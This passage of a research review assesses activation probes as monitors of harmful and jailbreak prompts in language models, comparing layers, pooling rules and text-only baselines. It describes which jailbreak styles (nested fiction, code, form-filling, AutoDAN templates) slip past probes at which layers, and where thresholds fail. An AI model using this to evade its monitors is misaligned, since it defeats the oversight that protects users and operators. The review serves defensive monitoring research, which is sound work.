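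For other properties of text, the gap between probes and word counts varies with the task. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.97 for probes that detect positive or negative sentiment, against 0.83 for TF-IDF. Sentiment often depends on combinations of words. For example, "not bad" is praise, although both words look negative on their own. The gap was much smaller for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF on the model's replies came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes' AUROC for Gemma-3-12B, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B.

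*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) found a much larger advantage for activations in catching unsafe items that a safety classifier had wrongly passed. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, a probe on the classifier's own activations caught between 29% and 81% of the missed items. A TF-IDF classifier using words, word pairs and character sequences from the same text caught between 7% and 56%. The probe caught more in all six cases, by at least 21.6 percentage points. The TF-IDF classifier used a default setting for regularisation, which limits how large its weights can get, while the probe's setting came from a search, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

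This is good evidence that activations can be more informative than word counts, but the task gives activations two advantages that a probe screening all incoming requests for harm does not have. The test items had already got past a classifier, so few of them are likely to contain words that make the harm obvious. The label also depends on the monitored network's own mistakes, and its activations may show that it was close to the opposite decision.

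### Sentence embeddings have had few tests

Chia and Pan (2025), in *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, trained support vector machines on sentence embeddings and on activations. They started with 1,850 jailbreak prompts that other researchers had collected from websites, Reddit and Discord, and added questions about cyberattacks. They ran the prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply showed that the jailbreak had worked, which the classifiers then had to predict. The control classifier used embeddings of the prompts from a version of MiniLM. The others used Llama's last-token activations before and after the attention step at every layer. All of them used an 80/20 split.

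The embedding classifier was 56.4% accurate. The best probe was 69.4% accurate and used activations after the attention step at layer 9 of 32, which is shallow by the definition used here. The best probe on activations before the attention step was 68.1% accurate, at the final layer.

This result supports shallow probes less than it first appears to, because a probe could win here without being better at recognising harm. Both classes consist of jailbreak prompts, so the task was to predict whether Llama would comply, rather than to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A classifier built on MiniLM embeddings can learn Llama's weaknesses only from the training examples, whereas the probe uses activations from Llama itself, taken just before it starts its reply.

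The numbers are also less decisive than they look. In the original data, 1,000 of the 1,850 prompts were labelled "jailbreak", so always guessing that label would be right 54% of the time. Chia and Pan relabelled the prompts, so the share may have changed, but 56.4% is probably not far above guessing. If the test set had 370 prompts, a fifth of the total, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 69.4% is the highest of more than 60 probe scores, so it is likely somewhat too high. Still, luck probably doesn't explain the whole 13-point gap.

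Truncation may also have hurt MiniLM's results. The version Chia and Pan used discards everything after the first 256 word pieces by default, and jailbreak prompts found online are often longer. An encoder that accepts longer texts would have been a fairer comparison.

Very few other studies put a sentence-embedding classifier beside a probe on the same data. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* is one that does. Most studies of harm probes choose other comparisons, and many leave out word counts as well. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and compared them only with guard models and GPT-4. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with the true-positive rate:

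F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached an F1 of 99% on direct requests from WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. Flagging every request in a balanced dataset gives an F1 of 67%, so 83% and 84% are less impressive than they look. Without a text-only baseline, the 99% could mean that the probe is excellent or that the prompts are easy to tell apart by their words.

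Khatri and colleagues conclude that information about safety is linearly separable in the activations. Their probe does not test this, because it is a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters, which can separate classes that no linear classifier could.

The size of a probe affects its score a good deal. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained three kinds of probe on all layers of Llama-3.2-3B and tested them on held-out prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. A linear classifier on pooled activations had an F1 of 73.5%. A probe that learned how to weight tokens and layers reached 80.5%, and one with its own attention modules and up to 35 million parameters reached 84.5%. All three used the same activations, so the 11-point difference between the smallest and largest probes came from the classifier. Comparing the largest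 probe with a linear word-count classifier would therefore change both the input features and the type of classifier. ToxicChat is hard enough for the probes' scores to differ, so a word-count or embedding classifier on the same split would have been informative, but Meyoyan and Del Corro compared their probes only with guard models, a fine-tuned T5 text classifier and a method based on the model's output probabilities.

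### What a near-perfect score shows about early layers

A probe that scores almost perfectly on one harmful and one harmless dataset may only be detecting which dataset a prompt came from, and mixing many datasets helps less than one might expect. The probe in *When Benchmarks Lie* had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation on 18 datasets, but another classifier on raw activations identified a prompt's source dataset with 89% accuracy.

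Probes on early layers also do well on these tests. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the first layer after the embedding, with BeaverTailsEval as the harmful class and Alpaca as the harmless one. Their accuracy was 94.2% for Gemma-3-4B, 97.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 97.1% for Qwen2.5-14B. Probes on the middle and last layers all scored at least 99.5%.

A linear classifier can separate the two datasets after a single layer. If the prompts are in chat format, attention must already have moved some information about the request to the end of the prompt. The test can also rule out a probe, since one that failed on such easy data would be useless as a monitor. But the first-layer scores are within the range that naive Bayes reached across the dataset pairs, so they do not show that the first layer adds anything to word counts.

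One way to test whether a harm probe recognizes datasets is to see whether it separates two harmless collections. A probe that ignored a prompt's source would have an AUROC close to 0.5 on this test. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran it with linear probes at layers 8 and 16 of Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer chat model. The layer-8 probe had an AUROC of only 0.643 on JailbreakBench, where the harmful and benign prompts share topics, but 0.866 on the two harmless collections. Its score therefore depended more on where a harmless prompt came from than on whether a prompt was harmful. The layer-16 probe did much better on JailbreakBench, with an AUROC of 0.933, but it also separated the harmless collections, with an AUROC of 0.792.

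## Detection accuracy measured layer by layer

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared only two layers of one model. In a layer sweep, researchers run the same prompts through a model, train a separate probe at every layer and compare the scores.

### Easy prompts need only a few layers

Zhou and colleagues ran an early layer-by-layer test in 2024 on base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their harmful prompts came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. At every layer, they trained a linear support vector machine and a small neural network with 100 hidden units on the last token's activation. Accuracy was close to chance on the token embeddings, approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later.

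A second sweep covered ten chat models and added jailbreak prompts as a third class. The table gives accuracy for five of the models. Guessing would be right about a third of the time if the classes were equal in size.

| Chat model | Layers | Linear, after layer 1 | Linear, after layer 3 | Linear, after layer 6 | Neural network, after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 0.853 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.971 |
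| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 0.758 | 0.911 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 0.722 | 0.822 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 32 | 0.318 | 0.831 | 0.996 | 0.973 |
| Falcon-7B | 32 | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.976 |

After one layer, the linear classifier's scores ranged from chance to nearly perfect, but the neural network scored at least 0.97 in all ten models. The first layer had therefore brought enough information to the end of the prompt to separate the three classes. Linear classifiers could use that information better after a few more layers.

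Part of that improvement may come from the classifier rather than the model. A support vector machine with default settings penalises large weights. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so activations in the first layers tend to be small, and a classifier needs large weights to separate them. Zhou and colleagues kept the default settings and do not mention rescaling the activations. Rescaling might have raised the linear scores in early layers.

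The sweep is still weak evidence that early layers represent harm, since the same kind of classifier could tell GPT-4's harmless prompts from Claude's. The jailbreak prompts came from three attack methods that leave obvious signs, such as nonsense text at the end or a long fictional setup. The classifiers may only have sorted prompts by source, which six layers are enough to do.

### Where depth matters more

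*NeuroBreak* used prompts that are harder to classify. It trained probes for Llama 3 on 3,600 prompts from the attack subset of the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench and validated them on another 400. The attacks included human-written templates and prompts generated by automated methods. Accuracy was lowest in the shallow layers, at 76%, passed 90% after layer 15, and peaked at 93% at layer 28. With 400 prompts, the standard error is about two percentage points at 76% and a little over one at 93%, so chance does not explain the rise, but the exact position of the peak means little.

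It is less clear what the probes detected. *NeuroBreak* calls the positive class "toxic" without stating whether this means a harmful request or a successful attack, and its displays sort the attacks into successful and failed ones. If "toxic" means successful, the probes predicted whether Llama 3 would comply, as Chia and Pan's did. Compliance is determined as the model prepares its reply, so later layers would have an advantage unrelated to recognising harm.

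Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) compared layers in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* because they wanted a small standalone classifier. They cut a language model off after each layer in turn and trained a linear classifier on the output. For the content-safety task, they used 2,500 unsafe prompts from SALAD-Bench, without the attacks, and 2,500 safe messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They tested on about 1,700 of these prompts and measured F1, averaged over the two classes.

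They report that performance usually peaks at 50% to 75% of a model's layers, but the peak is low and broad. For the content-safety task, the best layers they list are somewhat earlier:

| Model | Early layer | Best listed layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.95 (layer 5 of 24) | 0.95 (layer 12) | 0.95 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.94 (layer 4 of 16) | 0.96 (layer 7) | 0.94 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.95 (layer 9 of 32) | 0.96 (layer 12) | 0.94 |

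All three early layers are shallow, and each is within two points of the best. Since the safe and unsafe prompts came from different datasets, this is another easy task. But Sawtell and colleagues also trained classifiers to assign each prompt to one of 66 classes, "safe" and 65 kinds of harm. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the F1 was 0.72 at layer 5 and 0.73 at the last layer. Kinds of harm are mostly topics, so this suggests that a linear classifier can get nearly as much information about topic from a shallow layer as from the last one. It doesn't show whether a classifier using the same shallow layer can distinguish two requests on one topic.

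Depth made a larger difference when labels were scarce. On a second task, detecting prompts that try to change a chatbot's instructions, a classifier on the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B eventually reached an F1 of 0.96, against 0.98 at layer 12. But the first-layer classifier needed 900 training examples to beat GPT-4o's F1 of 0.92, while the layer-12 classifier needed 55 and the last-layer classifier needed 1,000. These counts depend on which examples were randomly sampled, but that is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference. An operator with thousands of labelled prompts could use a shallow layer with little loss of accuracy, but a middle layer is the better choice for one with only fifty.

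The computation saved also depends on how the monitor is used. Cutting Llama Guard 3 8B after layer 9 leaves 2.5 billion of its 7.5 billion parameters, so a standalone classifier needs much less computation. A probe on the model that answers the request saves computation only on requests it blocks, because the model has to run all its layers for the rest.

Neither Sawtell and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues trained a word-count classifier on the same prompts. Without that baseline, their comparisons between layers cannot show that a shallow layer detects more than a text-only classifier would.

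### Twelve small models and the layers that validation selected

Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models, made up of the base, chat and refusal-removed versions of one model from each of four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. For every layer, he fitted a direction on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. He chose the layer with the highest AUROC on another 50 of each, then evaluated it on a separate set of 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. This set included HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the safe prompts from XSTest, none of which he used for fitting or for choosing the layer.

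Most of his experiments take the maximum over the tokens of the plain prompt. For the four chat models, he also tried last-token pooling and prompts in chat format. The table shows the selected layer for each combination and its position as a share of the model's depth.

| Chat model (layers) | Maximum, plain prompt | Maximum, chat format | Last token, plain prompt | Last token, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
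| Qwen2.5-0.5B (24) | 22 (92%) | 20 (83%) | 14 (58%) | 12 (50%) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (24) | 22 (92%) | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) | 18 (75%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16) | 5 (31%) | 7 (44%) | 6 (38%) | 11 (69%) |
| Gemma-3-1B (26) | 19 (73%) | 15 (58%) | 16 (62%) | 15 (58%) |

For the base and refusal-removed versions, he used only maximum pooling on plain prompts. Validation selected the same layer as for the chat version in six of these eight models. The exceptions were the base versions of Qwen3.5 (layer 10) and Llama-3.2 (layer 6). Of all 24 selections, only two could fall in the first third of the model, both at layer 5 of Llama-3.2. If the numbering starts at zero, layer 5 is the sixth of 16 layers, just outside the first third.

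The layers Schwarz selected cover a similar range, from layer 10 of 32 (31%) in Llama-3.1-8B to layer 47 of 64 (73%) in Qwen2.5-32B. A shallow layer can therefore perform best, though this is rare.

Counting how often shallow layers were selected as best understates how well they detect harmful requests. In three of the four families, AUROC exceeded 0.92 from the early layers onward and stayed near its maximum, so the selected layer was only slightly better than many others. Validation could not rank these layers reliably because AdvBench and Alpaca prompts are easy to tell apart, and 50 of each are too few to show small differences.

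In the chat version of Qwen3.5, the layer that was best on the easy validation prompts was clearly worse on the broader evaluation set than a layer less than halfway up the model. Validation chose layer 22, where the difference between class averages had an AUROC of 0.964 on the evaluation set and caught 64% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Llorente-Saguer also tested at layer 10 whether directions from the base version transfer to this model. His figures imply that the chat model's own direction at that layer had an AUROC of 0.987 and caught about 82%.

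With maximum pooling on plain prompts, the highest score among the 12 models came from an early layer, layer 5 of the refusal-removed Llama-3.2, which had an AUROC of 0.991 and caught 89% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Layer 5 of the chat version had an AUROC of 0.988 and caught 86%. The chat version's best result came from a deeper layer, where a last-token probe at layer 11 on chat-formatted prompts had an AUROC of 0.999 and caught 96%. The pooling rule, prompt format and layer all differ between these two results, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from depth.

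Putting the prompt in chat format raised the last-token probes' average true-positive rate from 69% to 91% across the four chat models. The format adds closing tokens, and when the model reaches them, it has processed the whole request and is about to reply. An operator may gain more from changing the token position than from changing the layer.

### A dip that depends on the classifier

In Qwen2.5, unlike the other three families, the AUROC of the usual linear score with maximum pooling fell below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20 and recovered only near the final layer. All three versions of the model had the same dip. Taken alone, this curve would suggest that most of the model's layers hold little information about harm.

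Two other results from the same study contradict that reading. Llorente-Saguer also fitted a score based on the angle between the activation vector and a learned direction. For an activation vector h and a direction w of length one,

score = arccos(w·h / ‖h‖)

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Dividing by the length means that only the direction of the activation counts. This score stayed above 0.95 throughout the dip. And the last-token probe for the chat version, with an ordinary linear score, had an AUROC of 0.991 at layer 12, in the middle of the dip.

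The middle layers therefore contain the information. Since the angle-based score recovers it, large differences in length between activation vectors may lower the ordinary score, though Llorente-Saguer does not establish the cause. A low score at one layer is evidence only about the combination of pooling rule and classifier used there. The same caution applies to the weak linear scores that Zhou and colleagues found after the first layer of Mistral.

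Across the 12 models, the angle-based score caught 61% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 80% for the best linear direction, so it is not a better choice overall.

### Do early layers recognise jailbreaks?

If early layers represented the request inside a jailbreak as harmful, a shallow probe could catch attacks that succeed. Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about whether early layers do this.

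Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024), in *EEG-Defender*, concluded that early layers carry information about the harmful intent of jailbreaks. They projected activations onto two dimensions for 60 harmless prompts, 60 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 60 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks lay near the harmful prompts at layer 6 but had moved toward the harmless ones by layers 28 and 32. They also trained classifiers at each layer on ToxicChat, using the harmless messages and the harmful messages that the model refused. In both Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, the classifiers up to layer 12 caught more than 80% of the harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse. Classifiers at later layers caught fewer.

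He, Xu and colleagues (2024) found nearly the reverse in *JailbreakLens*. They took harmful prompts from AdvBench and had GPT-4 turn each into a safe counterpart, so that "how to steal personal information" became "how to protect personal information". Probes trained on these pairs were about 99% accurate from around layer 10 of Llama-2-7B. When tested on successful jailbreaks from seven attack methods, the probes in roughly the first ten layers classified most as safe. Probes in later layers recognised some kinds of attack as harmful, including those from the automated methods AutoDAN and PAIR. Attacks that hid the request in nested fiction, code or a form to fill in looked safe to the probes at every layer.

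The choice of model does not explain the conflict, because both studies used Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The token position probably doesn't either. He et al. used the last token of the prompt, and Zhao et al. used the activations that produce the model's first word, which are normally those at the last token. The two papers also share four attack methods, including AutoDAN and PAIR.

The training data differ much more. *EEG-Defender* used harmful and harmless prompts on different topics, with AdvBench prompts about crimes and weapons on one side and ordinary instructions on the other. Harmful and harmless messages in ToxicChat also largely differ in topic. A jailbreak of an AdvBench request still mentions the crime, so a classifier that detects topic would place it with the harmful prompts. *JailbreakLens* used safe prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones. A probe trained on them has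 to rely on the requested action, such as "steal" or "protect", and a long jailbreak can bury or disguise that word.

If this explanation is right, both results are consistent with early layers that represent a jailbreak's topic but don't represent its request in a form that carries over from short prompts. Neither study tested the explanation. Length and style could also matter, since jailbreaks are much longer than AdvBench prompts. ToxicChat also includes messages from users who were trying to get around refusals, so the classifiers in *EEG-Defender* may have learned to recognize such attempts.

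In their second sweep, Zhou and colleagues treated jailbreaks as a separate class. Linear classifiers distinguished them from both harmful and harmless prompts with at least 97% accuracy after six layers in all ten models, so jailbreaks need not be close to either group. A probe with only two classes must still assign them to one, and small differences in training data can change which one.

### Later layers may detect the coming refusal

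The studies also disagree about later layers, where the jailbreaks in *EEG-Defender* came to look harmless and some in *JailbreakLens* harmful. This is probably because the last token's activation increasingly reflects how the model is about to reply. Zhou and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. In aligned chat models, words typical of a refusal or of a helpful answer emerged from about layer 16 to layer 24, depending on the request. *JailbreakLens* did the same with the directions of two of its three types of probe. Each direction had words such as "Sure" at one end and words such as "cannot" and "Sorry" at the other.

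A probe in those layers can score well by detecting a coming refusal. The harmful training examples in *EEG-Defender* were all prompts the model had refused, while the test prompts were ones it had answered. At a layer that reflects the reply, the test prompts would look harmless because the model was about to answer them. The AutoDAN attacks in *JailbreakLens* also fit this explanation. In one, Llama-2-7B began its reply with a refusal but went on to help, and the probe classified the prompt as harmful.

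A monitor is most useful when the model fails to refuse, but a late last-token probe may fail in the same cases. A probe on an earlier layer would avoid this weakness, even if it were a few points less accurate on ordinary prompts.

In a case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025), an expert used the paper's system to examine AutoDAN attacks on Llama 3. Successful and failed attacks looked much alike in the early layers and began to differ clearly at layer 11. If this pattern holds, a probe in the first third of this model could hardly be detecting the coming refusal. The case study does not address whether such a probe would detect the harmful request.

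The defence that Zhao and colleagues built from their classifiers, also called *EEG-Defender*, is less shallow than their argument suggests, because it checks the first 24 of 32 layers. It refuses a request if more than 11 or 12 of the classifiers flag it, depending on the model. Against ten attack methods, it cut the average success rate from 87% to 8% on Vicuna and from 27% to 6% on Llama 2. The share of harmless prompts answered also fell, from 96% to 89% on Vicuna and from 94% to 92% on Llama 2. Vicuna's loss of almost seven points is well above the 1% that operators usually tolerate.

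The harmless prompts in that test were ordinary instructions, so the test does not show how the defence handles a harmless request formatted like an attack. Putting a request for a cake recipe into an AutoDAN template would help settle the dispute. If early classifiers flagged it as often as a request for a bomb in the same template, they would be detecting the template.

### What several layers add to one

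A single layer seems to offer little beyond its best direction. Llorente-Saguer removed the harmful direction from the activations of his four chat models and fitted a new one to the remainder. The new direction's average AUROC was only 0.598 with maximum pooling, and 0.780 with last-token pooling in chat format. A second linear probe at the same layer would therefore add little, but a probe at another layer might add more.

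Sim and Park measured the gain from combining layers on nine chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. They pooled seven safety benchmarks, including XSTest, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, trained on 70% of the prompts and tested on the rest. Their simplest good method is stacking. A linear probe at each layer l produces a score m_l, and a second logistic regression learns how much weight v_l to give each score:

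p = sigmoid(v_1·m_1 + … + v_L·m_L + b)

Each m_l is a linear function of the activations at its layer, so the stack is still a linear classifier, but it uses all L layers at once.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the last layer | 0.933 |
| Probe on the best single layer | 0.941 |
| Stack of class-average differences | 0.911 |
| Stack of trained linear probes | 0.954 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 |

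Geometry-Lite, Sim and Park's own method, uses 39 numbers to describe how the scores develop across the layers, such as the share of layers at which the prompt falls on the unsafe side. It does no better than the plain stack on average, but it shows that the numbers that matter are those describing position, meaning how far and at how many layers a prompt lies on the unsafe side. Movement from one layer to the next added almost nothing to the AUROC. This fits the flat curves that Llorente-Saguer found in three families, where the information appeared early and stayed.

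Combining layers does not always help, since the stack of class-average differences did worse than one well-trained probe. Using the best layer instead of the last raised AUROC by only 0.008, and stacking trained probes raised it by another 0.013, so an operator who can use every layer has less reason to search for the best one.

The gain was larger at low false-positive rates, where Geometry-Lite caught 7.9 percentage points more harmful prompts than the best single layer at a 3% rate and 6.4 points more at 5%. Sim and Park attribute the small difference in AUROC to test sets full of prompts whose wording makes the label obvious. On the three benchmarks they had designated as hard in advance, the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.868 and the stack 0.886. A harmless prompt that gets a high score at one layer may get ordinary scores at the others, which would explain why stacking mainly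 reduces false alarms.

The size of the gain varied by model family. AUROC rose from 0.926 to 0.948 in the smallest Llama model and only from 0.958 to 0.964 in the largest. The Gemma models gained at most 0.007, and the Qwen models between 0.018 and 0.028.

These stacks use every layer, so they lose the main advantage of a shallow monitor, which is reaching a verdict before the model has finished processing the prompt. The results do not show whether a stack of only the first ten layers would beat a single probe. But using more layers does not always improve detection of jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues varied how many layers their defence used on Vicuna while keeping the share of harmless prompts it answered at about 90%. Attacks succeeded about 5% more often when the defence included the last quarter of the layers than when it stopped at layer 24.

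## Requests with the same topic and different intent

A monitor that detects only topic can do well on most ordinary benchmarks, but not on matched pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless request share a topic. It gives both requests in a pair the same score, so its AUROC over the whole set is exactly 0.5, which is chance level. Any higher AUROC must come from something that differs within the pairs.

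That something need not be intent, since the same telltale words may recur from pair to pair, so a matched-pair test still needs a text-only baseline. Tests of this kind also differ in what they hold constant:

| Test | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Alarming word and phrasing | What the word applies to |
| Schwarz's pairs | Topic and form of the request | Requested action |
| Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts | Sentence structure | Harmful words |

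Only Schwarz's pairs are matched pairs in the strict sense, because XSTest and the cleaned prompts usually change the topic as well as the intent. The cleaned prompts test whether a probe still reacts to the form of a harmful request after the harmful content is removed.

### Alarming words in both classes

Tsatsos trained probes for four base models on XSTest, which has ten types of safe prompt, such as homonyms, figurative language and historical events, and eight types of unsafe contrast. He put each safe type with its contrast, which gave eight groups. He then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, repeating this for every group, so a probe tested on homonyms was trained without them.

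The text-only classifiers used the same groups. The best of them counted sequences of three to five characters and had an AUROC of 0.728. Adding pairs of adjacent words to a single-word classifier made almost no difference. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931. In all four models, they beat the character classifier on all eight groups, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. The eight results are not independent, because any two training sets share six of their seven groups, but the agreement across models makes luck an unlikely explanation.

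Tsatsos then trained each classifier on all of XSTest and tested it on 1,319 safe but alarming prompts and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench. The table also shows the share of prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold, an estimated probability of 0.5.

| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Alarming but safe prompts flagged | Alpaca prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
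| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Character sequences | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – | – |

On OR-Bench, the probes' lead over the character classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The character classifier's score fell by about 0.09, and the probes' scores fell by between 0.09 and 0.24. For Llama, the uncertainty intervals of the two classifiers overlap.

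In the last two columns, the probes almost never flagged an ordinary instruction but flagged about a third of the safe prompts that sound dangerous. When Tsatsos kept the toxic prompts and used Alpaca as the harmless class, every AUROC was between 0.944 and 0.998. This suggests that most of what separates toxic prompts from ordinary ones is also present in prompts that only sound harmful. Wrong labels in OR-Bench may account for some of these flags, but a very large share of the labels would have to be wrong to explain a flag rate of 42%.

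An exploratory check weakly supports the same conclusion. Tsatsos took the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one and looked up which vocabulary items score highest along it. In the two larger Qwen models, these included "anonymous", "sex" and "dispose", words one would expect in unsafe prompts. In the other two models, the list was unreadable.

The XSTest result is good evidence that the probes use more than word counts. It is weaker evidence that they detect intent, because the safe and unsafe prompts usually differ in topic too. A sentence embedding might draw the same distinction, but Tsatsos did not test one, so the result does not show that a probe is needed.

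The main question was whether a probe still works after a developer replaces the model. Each base model's probe was applied unchanged to a chat version and to a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If rotation were the only cause of loss, a rotation of θ would leave the probe with cos θ of the separation between the classes, or 82% at 35°. On the R1-trained models it kept 88% to 98%, so part of the rotation was probably in directions the probe ignores. The threshold transferred less well, as the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the alarming but safe OR-Bench prompts on the R1-trained models.

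A threshold set on one dataset can also miss most of the harmful prompts in another. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the base-model probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

### One topic, two requested actions

Schwarz built a stricter test from 450 matched pairs. A request counts as harmful if carrying it out would materially help someone cause harm. The harmless request in each pair is for legitimate work on the same subject, such as analysis, content moderation, prevention or authorised defence. Dangerous vocabulary does not determine the label, nor does material the user wants translated or inspected.

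The main set has 70 pairs, seven in each of ten categories. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the candidates, with 20 to 38 words per request, and Schwarz reviewed 140 of them by hand to choose the 70. The other three sets have 43, 120 and 217 pairs. A second language model labelled all 900 requests separately and agreed with Schwarz on 94% of them. When shown both requests in a pair, it rated the topic as the same in 93% of pairs but the form of the request as the same in only 72%, so some pairs may contain clues in their phrasing.

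The probes were trained on broad data whose harmful prompts came from AdvBench. Each probe's direction was the difference between the two classes' average activations in one of five models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Schwarz applied each direction and its threshold to the pairs unchanged. The table compares these probes with logistic probes and word-count classifiers given the same kind of training.

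| Classifier | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, 70 pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, difference of averages | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 83–93% | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Probes, logistic regression | 0.999–1.000 | 0.799–0.893 | 94–97% | 43–67% | 1–7% |
| Counts of words | 0.976 | 0.535 | 59% | 73% | 66% |
| Counts of character sequences | 0.987 | 0.567 | 70% | 79% | 80% |

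The word-count classifier did nearly as well as the probes on the broad data but fell almost to chance on the pairs. At its threshold, the character classifier blocked slightly more of the harmless requests in the pairs than the harmful ones. The probes also did much worse on the pairs, but they stayed well above both text-only classifiers. This is the clearest evidence so far that activations hold information about a request that a word-count classifier trained on the same data misses.

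None of the probes would make a usable filter for this kind of request. The difference-of-averages probes block most legitimate work on sensitive topics. Logistic regression blocks little of it but misses from a third to more than half of the harmful requests. Schwarz also tried two non-linear classifiers on the same activations, which caught 20% to 57% of the harmful requests. In the other three sets, the difference-of-averages probes also blocked many of the harmless partners, from 47% to 100%.

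This weakness did not show up on XSTest. The main probes rarely blocked its safe prompts, and the logistic ones flagged none of the 250, possibly because these prompts are short and mostly about harmless things, such as Python processes. The harmless prompts in Schwarz's pairs are longer and concern real attacks, fraud and weapons. An operator who tested only on XSTest would have deployed these probes with too much confidence.

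### Why good ranking can coexist with a useless threshold

A probe can score the harmful request above its harmless partner in nine pairs out of ten and still block nearly every harmless partner. Suppose its score is the sum of a topic part and an action part, where the action part is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. Ordinary requests, such as those for recipes, score 0.

| Topic | Topic part | Harmful request | Harmless partner |
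|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Fraud | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Burglary | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The two requests in each pair have the same topic score, so the harmful one always scores higher overall and the ranking within pairs is perfect. A threshold of 1.5 also separates all three harmful requests from the recipes, which gives a perfect result on the broad test. However, the same threshold blocks the harmless request in all three pairs.

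Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At 4.5, the monitor misses the burglary request and still blocks the harmless malware request. The threshold has to be at least 6 to let every harmless request through, and at 6 the monitor catches only one of the three harmful requests. The AUROC over the six requests is 6/9, or 0.67, and the average of the miss rate and the false-block rate is at least one third at any threshold. For Schwarz's five probes, that average was between 0.229 and 0.329, even with thresholds fitted on other matched pairs.

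A separate threshold for each topic would work in the example, but the operator would first need to identify the topic and have a set of labelled harmless requests about it.

The example also suggests why broad training produces such scores. Let u be a direction in activation space that represents topic and v a perpendicular one that represents the requested action, both of length one. Suppose that the average harmful and harmless training prompts differ by a along u and by b along v. The difference of averages is then

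w = a·u + b·v

The probe gives weight a to the topic direction u and weight b to the intent direction v. Two requests in a matched pair differ only along v, so if they differ by b, their scores differ by b². Moving both requests one unit along u raises both scores by a. With a = 3 and b = 1, the difference in intent changes the score by 1 and the topic shift changes it by 3. The probe has a component for intent, but differences in topic affect the score much more.

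Schwarz's data fit this account. The closer the topic match, the more of the topic part cancels. When Schwarz replaced each harmless partner with another from the same category, the share of comparisons ranked correctly fell from 83% to 71% for the Llama-3.1-8B probe and from 89% to 76% for the Mistral-7B probe. The drop was smallest for Qwen2.5-32B, from 93% to 88%, and its statistical significance was borderline.

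The loss is also larger than it looks from the AUROCs. Under the normal-curve formula, the class averages are about four standard deviations apart at an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999, but only about 0.7 and 1.5 standard deviations apart at AUROCs of 0.701 and 0.860.

### What training on matched pairs changes

If broad training gives topic too much weight, training on matched pairs should correct that, because topic no longer helps predict the label. Schwarz trained new classifiers on four fifths of the 70 pairs and tested them on the rest, without splitting any pair between the two sets.

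| Input | AUROC, trained on broad data | AUROC, trained on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.701–0.893 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word counts | 0.535–0.567 | about 0.955 |
| MiniLM sentence embedding | – | 0.908 |

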